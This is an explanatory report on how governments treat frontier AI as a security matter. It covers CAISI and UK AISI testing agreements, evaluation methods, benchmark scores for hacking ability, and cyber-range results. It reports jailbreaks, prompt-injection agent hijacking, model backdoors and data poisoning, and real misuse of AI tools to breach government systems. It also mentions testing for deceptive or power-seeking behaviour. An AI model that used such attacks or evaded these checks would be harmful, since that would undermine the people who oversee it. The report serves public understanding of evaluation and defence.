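# Frontier AI as a National Security Technology: Private Security Institutes and Partnerships with Government

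## Why governments treat frontier models as a security matter

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. A handful of companies, called developers, train them. The main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. The American and British governments have each run an institute to test these models since 2023, and armed forces, intelligence services and cyber-defence agencies have since taken an interest too.

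Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. The weights fit on a few portable drives, and anyone who copies them has the model. Developers add safeguards to stop a model from giving dangerous help. They train the model to refuse, filter questions and answers, and restrict who gets access. The filters and access rules work only on the developer's own service, so a thief who runs copied weights elsewhere escapes them.

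A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's capabilities and safeguards before release. Testers often need a special version of the model, because when a model refuses a question about nerve agents, they can't tell whether it could have answered. When CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it noted that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

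Governments treat frontier models as a security matter for three reasons: a model can help an attacker, it can serve the state's own forces, and a rival can steal or sabotage it. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers all three in one sentence of policy, which calls for hardening information systems against external threats, protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, and cultivating the country's own AI capabilities. These aims conflict. Fear of attackers is a reason to restrict a model, military usefulness is a reason to buy it early and on broad terms, and fear of theft is a reason to guard a software company as closely as a missile manufacturer.

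### Help for attackers

According to IBTimes UK's *Spy Agencies Say AI Cyber Threats Are Only Months Away* (2026), a single attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to breach nine Mexican government bodies, steal sensitive records and automate much of the work. The account is third-hand (the outlet took it from the news site Security Affairs, which relied on researchers at the company Gambit Security), so the details deserve some caution. But both products were on general sale, so the attacker needed no secret laboratory or stolen model weights. Officials worry about what a similar attacker could do with a stronger model.

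That worry led the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, to issue a joint public warning on 22 June 2026. Six officials signed it, including two Americans, the cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The text, available as the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), contains two claims about "months", which press coverage tended to merge. In the first, a forecast, the signatories expected frontier models to exceed what industry anticipates and to transform both attack and defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The second, about planning, is that an organisation's assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months. The signatories wrote that adversaries were already using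 AI, and neither claim predicts that AI-assisted attacks will begin in a few months, although the IBTimes UK headline suggests this.

The signatories' statement gave no evidence for its forecast and cited no test result, specific model or incident, although the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, had by then published measurements of rapid progress in models' hacking skills. The statement recommended cutting unnecessary internet connections, installing security fixes faster, replacing unsupported systems, limiting access to critical ones and rehearsing for a breach. The signatories conceded that "These actions are not new". CNA's news report *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns* called the document light on details and mostly a restatement of core advice.

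Outside commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, expected AI to intensify existing activity, such as reconnaissance, deceiving employees and writing malicious software, rather than replace it with entirely new methods. It also saw new openings for attackers where companies build models into their own operations, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security and spent 15 years in the Five Eyes intelligence community, told ClearanceJobs (2026) that people underestimate the threat and are "horribly behind" in grasping how fast AI can take an attack from start to finish.

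These two views are fairly easy to reconcile, because Strand's complaint is about speed and the law firm also expected attacks to become faster. Much of computer security relies on time, above all the time a system's owner has to install a fix between the discovery of a flaw and its first use by an attacker. An old method can still work against such a defence if it is carried out much faster. CISA acted on that reasoning the same month when, as CNA reported, it cut the deadline for government officials to deal with serious flaws in their networks to three days, citing AI threats. Because such a deadline is expensive to meet, it is better evidence of what officials believed than the wording of the warning.

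### Service to the state

A model that can find unknown flaws in a system is useful to defenders as well as attackers. In June 2026, according to Global News' *Five Eyes issue ‘call to action’*, Canada confirmed that it had gained access to Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that the company was restricting to selected customers because of its hacking ability. Canada said it was using the model to test the security of government and critical systems. Soon afterwards the US government directed Anthropic to withhold the model from foreign nationals. Canada, a close ally, learned that Washington could cut off its access to a model it was using for its own defence.

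Armed forces want AI for military operations as well as for securing networks. The Pentagon's central AI office supports the Maven Smart System, which combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors and helps staff find targets. Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's AI work, described the purpose of his office as "decisive military superiority across every domain", in remarks carried by The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Maven began in 2017 by analysing drone video, well before chatbots became a mass product. The Pentagon now also buys general-purpose models from companies that also sell them to other customers, which gives those companies a say in the terms of military use that makers of artillery shells never had.

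### Theft and sabotage

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While building ties with Chinese technology companies, he had copied confidential files about the chips and software Google uses to train large models. Such know-how helps a rival train its own models. Stolen model weights would let the rival skip training, so security specialists consider them more valuable.

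Sabotage means tampering with a model so that it fails or misbehaves when it matters. One way to do this is to tamper with the training data. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that CAISI studies whether hostile actors could compromise the datasets used to train American systems. Imported products could also be sabotaged. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, CAISI's tasks include checking adversaries' AI systems for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that stay dormant until a particular input triggers them. These accounts describe what officials look for and are not evidence that they have found sabotage in a frontier model.

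### Who builds, who knows

Most earlier technologies of comparable military importance began inside the state. The US government paid for the atomic bomb, owned the plants and classified the designs. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, it also kept ownership of the fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. Private companies, by contrast, raise the money for frontier models, do the research and sell the results to the public, often before any military has used them. Their staff know the most about how a model was made, how it behaves and how its safeguards fail.

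The agencies know which foreign groups are planning attacks and with what tools, and their scientists have classified knowledge of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A developer cannot lawfully look up whether its model's answer about a warhead is correct. A weapons scientist could tell quickly, but needs the developer to supply the model. Each side has something the other needs, but neither can easily force the other to provide it, because much of the agencies' information is secret by law and developers have mostly submitted models for testing under voluntary agreements.

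In the United States, several bodies share the government's side of this work. The Pentagon commands the armed forces and buys technology for them. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects classified and military networks, and Executive Order 14409 adds a classified review of models with strong hacking skills to its duties. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and advises the private owners of infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurements and voluntary technical standards, and houses CAISI. The Department of Energy runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. These formal duties don't fully determine who makes decisions, though. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributed the government's action against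 Mythos to a contest for influence among people close to the president, in which CAISI's technical findings seem to have mattered little.

### Four kinds of institute

Because the knowledge is split in this way, governments and companies have turned to specialised institutes that can work with both. The institutes differ in who funds them, what they are allowed to see and whom they can risk displeasing.

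Government testing institutes, such as CAISI and UK AISI, can hold secrets, call on the intelligence services and present their findings to ministers. They also depend on the politicians above them. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that critics feared for the independence of their findings. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre prominence and money, which is a fair point given its budget of $10 million a year.

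A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a privately run institute that works for a government sponsor under restrictions on outside work. The model grew out of the Second World War. In 1945 the US Army Air Forces set up Project RAND inside the Douglas Aircraft Company to avoid losing the civilian scientists who had helped win the war. The arrangement was awkward because Douglas also competed to sell aircraft to the Air Force, and in 1948 RAND became an independent nonprofit corporation. Others followed during the Cold War, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for air defence and the Aerospace Corporation for missiles and satellites. RAND still runs several FFRDCs and also does research for other clients.

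The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for US government purchasing, now sets the terms for federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). An FFRDC may see sensitive government data and suppliers' proprietary data beyond what an ordinary contractor sees. In return, it must act in the public interest, stay free of conflicts of interest and not use its privileged access to compete with private companies. Its agreement with its sponsor lasts at most five years before review and renewal. Frontier AI seems to need a similar expert body that both a spy agency and a company can trust with secrets. But the government has less leverage over frontier developers than it had over Cold War missile makers. A missile maker lived on government orders and had to open its books to the government's chosen experts, whereas a frontier developer earns most of its money from other customers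 and can refuse.

An industry association belongs to its member companies. The main one in this field is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Rivals can use such a body to warn one another of threats or agree on testing methods without government clearance. An association is badly placed to publish damaging results about its members because they fund it.

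A private nonprofit is not legally answerable to developers or security agencies, though its donors have their own priorities. METR, a California group that measures how long and difficult a task a model can complete on its own, is an established example. The Frontier Security Institute is one of the newer private bodies that offer to work between developers and security agencies. A nonprofit can hire quickly and publish what a ministry might suppress. But it has no right of access, so it can see an unreleased model only if the developer agrees and a classified file only if an agency agrees, and either can later withdraw its consent.

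### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

The names of the American bodies changed in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The order, printed in full in the Hindustan Times article *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies to correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. It does not alter statutes or require changes to existing regulations, contracts or presidential orders, so earlier documents keep the old term.

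The order changes the term but not its legal definition. "Super Intelligence" covers whatever the existing statute calls artificial intelligence, which is essentially any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) predicted confusion between the two. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, which Congress would have to pass.

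CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted more emphasis on innovation and national security. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, with its programmes unchanged. The Department of Defense now also calls itself the Department of War, though its legal name remains the same.

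Compliance with the rebrand has been patchy. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that calls a project the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down. California's governor ordered his state's agencies to keep the older term.

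## CAISI and its testing agreements with developers

CAISI started in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, with no power to regulate. Its job was to work out how to test frontier models and to persuade developers to submit theirs. The institute signed its first formal agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to *US AI Safety Institute* on the EA Crux Project's online wiki. The agreements covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. By the end of that year, the institute and its British counterpart, UK AISI, had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude before release. UK AISI lists both evaluations among its publications.

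### Changes of name and task

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that its main role stayed more or less the same. CAISI would still write security guidance, help industry develop voluntary standards, sign voluntary agreements and evaluate models. Most of the changes concerned foreign systems, which CAISI would now check for backdoors and other weaknesses.

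By March 2026 this competitive side had become prominent. CAISI's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, presented five focus areas to a NIST advisory committee: spreading AI through the American economy, promoting its adoption abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries (NIST, 2026). Testing unreleased American models isn't listed explicitly, though it could fall under secure deployment.

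NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on 5 May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of participating developers to five. The agreements allow testing before release, further assessment afterwards and work in classified environments. NIST also said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan, but didn't describe the new terms.

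The centre kept these duties when it was renamed CAISSI in the autumn. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs it to lead unclassified evaluations, to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The same small body therefore measures the dangers of American models and promotes American products abroad, and a damaging finding about an American model would make that promotion harder.

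Control of the centre has changed more than its written duties have. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

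### What happens in an evaluation

In the tests of American models for which CAISI has published its methods, the developer kept the weights, and CAISI sent questions and tasks to the model through a cloud service, much as a business customer would. This is cheap and doesn't expose the weights to theft from a government computer, but it limits the tests to the model's behavior, because examining its internal workings requires the weights.

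The developer then changes the safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, distinguishes model-level safeguards, which are refusals trained into the model, from system-level safeguards, which sit around the model, such as a separate classifier that blocks a dangerous exchange. To measure the hacking ability of three American models for comparison, CAISI used versions with the system-level safeguards off and the model-level safeguards on. With the system-level safeguards on, blocked tasks would have counted as failures.

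CAISI tests the safeguards separately, on the configuration the public gets. The trained refusals stayed on in the capability tests, so the capability scores in the GLM-5.2 report could be somewhat low if a model declined tasks it could do. NIST's announcement of the May agreements mentions versions with safeguards "reduced or removed", so some unpublished tests may use models with weaker safeguards or none.

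CAISI relies on the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs, for subjects beyond its own expertise. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names four founding members in November 2024: the Pentagon, the National Institutes of Health, and the departments of Energy and Homeland Security. The NSA, CISA and ten national laboratories took part through their parent departments. By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies. They lend specialists and equipment, devise tests with CAISI, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. They work on subjects including radiological and chemical weapons, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. CAISI could not afford to employ experts in all of these, so the taskforce is probably its most valuable asset,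 although the experts work for other agencies, which can call them back.

Some tests have to take place in secret. A realistic test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon requires classified questions and answers, which cannot pass through an ordinary commercial service. Cleared staff have to run the test on a secure system with access to the model. NIST's announcement does not describe a procedure for this. Because the centre's mandate covers unclassified evaluations, the secret ones are presumably run by taskforce members with cleared staff and secure computers, such as the weapons laboratories or the NSA, which has a classified benchmark of hacking skill. A developer whose staff lack clearance may be told that its model failed but not which question it failed on.

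CAISI has looked for technical ways around this problem. In March 2026, it joined with OpenMined, a nonprofit, to develop methods of evaluating a model while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). If such methods worked well, a tester could use secret questions on a proprietary model without either side revealing its secrets to the other.

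After the tests, CAISI and the other agencies give feedback to the developer, which decides what to do about it. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said its work with NIST had given it insights into two novel vulnerabilities, and the company widened the partnership to cover red-teaming of its AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Developers have a good reason to take part, since government specialists look for flaws in their products at little cost to them. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents its agreement as joint research that combines government expertise with the company's experience of running AI systems at scale.

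### How little reaches the public

In May 2026, NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Only a handful have public results. Besides the two joint tests of 2024, CAISI had by then published evaluations of earlier DeepSeek models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 followed in July. The reports published since 2024 all evaluate Chinese models and include American models only for comparison. In its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI gave models a "CCP alignment score", which refers to the Chinese Communist Party, as well as scores for hacking and mathematics.

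CAISI has decent reasons to withhold some results. A report on an unreleased model could reveal a company's plans or show attackers where the safeguards are weak, and developers might share less if they expected bad publicity. These reasons are much weaker once a model is on sale and its developer has fixed the flaws. Outsiders can read how CAISI rated a Chinese model's safeguards, but they usually can't find out what it told an American developer before a launch or whether the developer acted on it.

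CAISI then stopped publishing even its reports on Chinese models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, dates the first questions from Congress about the halt to August. NIST has announced guidance from the centre on handling incidents during training and evaluation, but this is advice to developers and doesn't assess any model.

### The evaluation of GLM-5.2

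The report on GLM-5.2, dated 8 July 2026, shows in detail how CAISI works. Z.ai, a Beijing company, had released the model in June as an open-weight model that anyone could download, so CAISI needed no agreement with the company. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on rented cloud servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. It began by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results to check that the installation worked properly.

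CAISI then tested GLM-5.2 and several American models on the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The most relevant one for security is ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes it, and must write the most powerful exploit it can. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to carry out an attack. The benchmark has 16 milestones, from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code, and a model's score is the percentage of available milestones it reaches. The table shows some of CAISI's reported results.

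| Benchmark | What it tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Building exploits | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
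| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| SMT 2025 | Advanced school mathematics | 97.8% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 95.0% |

The models score almost the same on mathematics and science because these tests have become too easy to separate them. They differ much more in hacking and programming. PortBench deserves particular weight because CAISI wrote it and has kept it private, so no developer can have trained a model on the answers. Z.ai placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench CAISI found it well below Opus 4.6, which is older than both.

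To combine the benchmarks into one figure, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) explained that each model *i* gets an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means DeepSeek's model would succeed about 7% of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

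CAISI also uses the scale to express a gap in months, by finding the American model with a similar score and checking its release date. By that measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking. A model that anyone could download and alter had therefore reached the level of a leading American product in hacking within about four months. The estimated gap depends heavily on which benchmarks are used. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, its model looked only about two months behind. CAISI had fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, which is a good reason to prefer its estimate.

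GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results in CAISI's tests. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get past a refusal. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same kind of work without the stated bad intent. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. It resisted agent hijacking well, a form of prompt injection through emails, calendar entries and documents, and none of the public attacks succeeded.

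These findings apply to the model as CAISI ran it, and CAISI warned that Z.ai's own online service might behave differently. More importantly, anyone who has the weights can remove the trained refusals, so CAISI treated its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. For an open-weight model, capability scores are a better guide to the danger than safeguard results.

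Two weeks later CAISI and UK AISI published a joint report on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and the way the model was hosted limited the testers to a selection of hacking tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's earlier report had put GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, and the two institutes did not explain the difference. Such scores shift with the details of a test run, but this difference is too small to change the ranking.

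### Dependence on the developers

CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without asking Z.ai because the weights were public. It can test an unreleased American model only if the developer agrees, and the developer can release the model whatever CAISI finds, because the agreements are voluntary. Meta, one of the main American developers, was not among the five with agreements in May 2026. CAISI also relies on developers to supply versions with the right safeguards removed. A model that still refused a few dangerous tasks would seem less capable than it is.

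Companies have commercial reasons to cooperate. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, to support evaluation when agencies purchase AI. Nick Patience, an analyst at The Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that the new agreements were a form of "political insurance" for corporate buyers, because choosing a supplier out of favour with the Commerce Department was risky. He also pointed out that this protection has limits. Anthropic had taken part in CAISI's evaluations for well over a year when the Pentagon designated it a security risk in March 2026.

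The other weakness is the centre's limited funding and high turnover. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since been acting director. Other staff have also left. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

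The lack of money limits which tests CAISI can run. Rented cloud servers are good enough for weights that anyone can download, but developers are unlikely to put the weights of an unreleased flagship model on them. Without a secure facility of its own, CAISI has to test American models from outside or borrow a facility from another agency.

### A larger centre, and the case against it

The most detailed plan for fixing this is *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which a policy fellow wrote for the Federation of American Scientists in 2025. It proposes an enlarged centre called "CAISI+", still within the Commerce Department. The centre would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, roughly seven to fifteen times the present budget, and would employ 80 to 150 technical staff. It would test models for dangerous abilities and for deceptive or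 power-seeking behaviour, and fund research into making AI reliable. Its director would become the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could call emergency meetings of senior national security officials.

The plan centres on a secure computing facility. Testing needs far less computing than training, and the fellow cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, compared with 16,000 for training one large Meta model. Because the facility would hold the weights of leading models and perhaps questions about nuclear weapons design, hostile states would try hard to break in. The fellow therefore wants it cut off from outside networks and built to Security Level 5, the standard RAND has outlined for resisting such attackers. The fellow says that no existing data centre or AI laboratory is secure enough and that reaching that level will take new research. If that research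 fails, CAISI+ can't safely hold weights and loses much of its advantage over the present centre. Less sensitive tests would run on Department of Energy computers under a formal partnership. Until the secure facility is ready, the centre would borrow classified computers from the department's laboratories for sensitive tests.

The fellow wanted full capacity by early 2027, and warned that work had to start at once because secure buildings take so long. In November 2026 the budget was still $10 million, so that date is out of reach. Congress has concentrated on writing CAISI into law, which would make it harder for a commerce secretary to rename or remake the centre. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* describes a Senate bill from February 2026 that would do this and make it easier for the government to hire technical experts. In June the House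 science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte with a similar aim, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The administration's argument for a limited centre, made in Lutnick's 2025 statement, is that officials had used national security as a pretext for regulation and were holding innovators back. CAISI+ gives some grounds for that worry, because the fellow suggests that the White House study whether the government needs powers to demand documents or require access to models. A developer that now hands over a model with its filters off, and hears about the flaws in private, might become more guarded if the same testers could use their findings against it. Some of the expansion would also duplicate what the government already has, since the national laboratories own secure computers and employ weapons scientists,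 and CAISI can reach them through the taskforce. The restriction to "demonstrable risks" is also defensible. The fellow concedes that the level of risk from current models is very uncertain, and a small staff may do better to measure hacking well than to look for power-seeking, which is much harder to test.

These are stronger arguments against new legal powers than against more money. A centre can stay voluntary and still employ enough people to test five developers' models properly, and relying on borrowed experts works only while other agencies can spare them. Keeping the centre small does not protect its independence either, as the turnover of directors and the White House's growing role show. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), a later proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, relies less on government testers. It argues that safety claims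 still rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by firms they pick, and it calls for a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. This overlooks CAISI's work, but it is close to the truth for anyone outside government who wants to check a claim about a new American model while CAISI's results stay private.

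## The UK AI Security Institute

Like CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, or AISI in its own publications) needs developers' consent to test their models, but it publishes far more of what it finds. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and attracting technical specialists on lower salaries than companies pay. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

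### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a UK government press release issued the same day, listed the risks the institute would study: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would research criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

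The institute's testing changed less than its new name suggests. In its first year, UK AISI had already built tests for hacking, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents and safeguards. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start, and Kyle said the work "won't change". The institute also continued some work outside security, and has since published studies of whether chatbots misinform voters, how much AI speeds up office work and why models flatter their users.

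In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle gave two main reasons for the institute's new name. He said it matched what most people would expect such an institute to do, since its staff were scientists and should not decide what counts as discrimination. He also said businesses would adopt AI only if they trusted it, so work on security would help the economy grow. He added that the safeguards of every model the institute had tested could be evaded, but promised that testing was "not a barrier to market access". Ten days later Kyle (2025) gave the chair of the Commons science committee much the same explanation of the name.

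These are good reasons to test dangerous capabilities, which the institute was already doing, but they explain the timing of the name change less well. The new name also brought Britain closer to Washington, where CAISI dropped "safety" from its own name four months later, although Kyle didn't give that as a reason.

### The defence laboratory and the cyber agency

The more practical change was in the institute's partners. Kyle said that UK AISI would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research arm, to assess the "dual-use" scientific abilities of frontier models, meaning those useful for both medicine and weapons. Dstl's scientists at Porton Down study defences against chemical and biological weapons, and the institute needs Dstl's help for the same reason CAISI needs the American weapons laboratories. Dstl does not appear in AISI's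 public list of its work up to late October 2026, so outsiders know little about the partnership's results.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, is a more visible partner. UK AISI measures what models can do, and the NCSC turns the findings into advice for businesses. The two have written jointly about how defenders can use frontier models. They have also examined whether AI companies could adopt a practice from ordinary software, in which outsiders privately report flaws to the maker so that it can fix them.

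Kyle also told the institute to test models from any country. He said it could not discuss those results publicly but would share them with allies. AISI has since relaxed that position, publishing the joint report with CAISI on Kimi K3 and a comparison of models' hacking skills. In the comparison, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both Chinese open-weight models, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

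Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, objected to the partnership with Dstl. She took it as a sign that Britain was moving towards using frontier models in defence. She argued that such models have security flaws and that an adversary could extract sensitive data used to train them. She feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would clear these systems for military use before they were ready, and she wanted safety evaluations insulated from partnerships with industry.

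The first part of this objection overstates what Kyle announced. He described research into how models could help someone make weapons, and he gave the institute no role in approving military systems. The institute has hardly vouched for developers' models in its published findings either. Khlaaf's point about independence is harder to answer, because the government used the same press release to announce the institute's new name and a partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests.

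### Agreements with developers

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that its access to unreleased models, on which its whole approach depends, has come under threat. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position while calls for regulation grow.

The government has tried to secure access through broad partnerships. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), published on 11 December, the company gives the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models" and shares information about signs of accelerating progress and emerging security risks. The memorandum lasts 36 months, is voluntary and has no legal force. It does not define "priority", which leaves open how early the institute gets a model and which safeguards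 the company removes.

Most of the memorandum concerns matters other than testing. Google may offer "Gemini for Government" to British departments, will try to adapt its Gemini model to England's school curriculum, and gives British scientists early use of its research tools. The parties agreed that taking part would neither help nor harm Google in bids for public contracts, a sensible protection against favouritism. But the department that houses the Institute still wants Google's goodwill for these other purposes, which is the sort of entanglement Khlaaf had in mind.

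A separate research agreement covers joint scientific work by AISI and Google DeepMind staff. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* promises shared data and joint publications, beginning with AI's effect on the economy and the monitoring of chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Google DeepMind's own account, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), describes this as foundational safety research.

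The agreement with Microsoft followed on 5 May 2026, the same day CAISI announced its own. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* covers methods for testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and research on how chatbots treat users in sensitive situations. The short announcement does not mention early access to models. Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further in practice. AISI credits both with supplying non-public tools and details of how their safeguards work.

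### The 32-step attack

The institute's best-known results come from its cyber tests. The simpler tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must break into a small system and find a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could solve an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was supplying only to selected organisations, solved them 73% of the time.

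A puzzle tests one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to combine many, so the institute built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Each model can use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

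Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes the kind of computers that run industrial machinery. It got stuck in the office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

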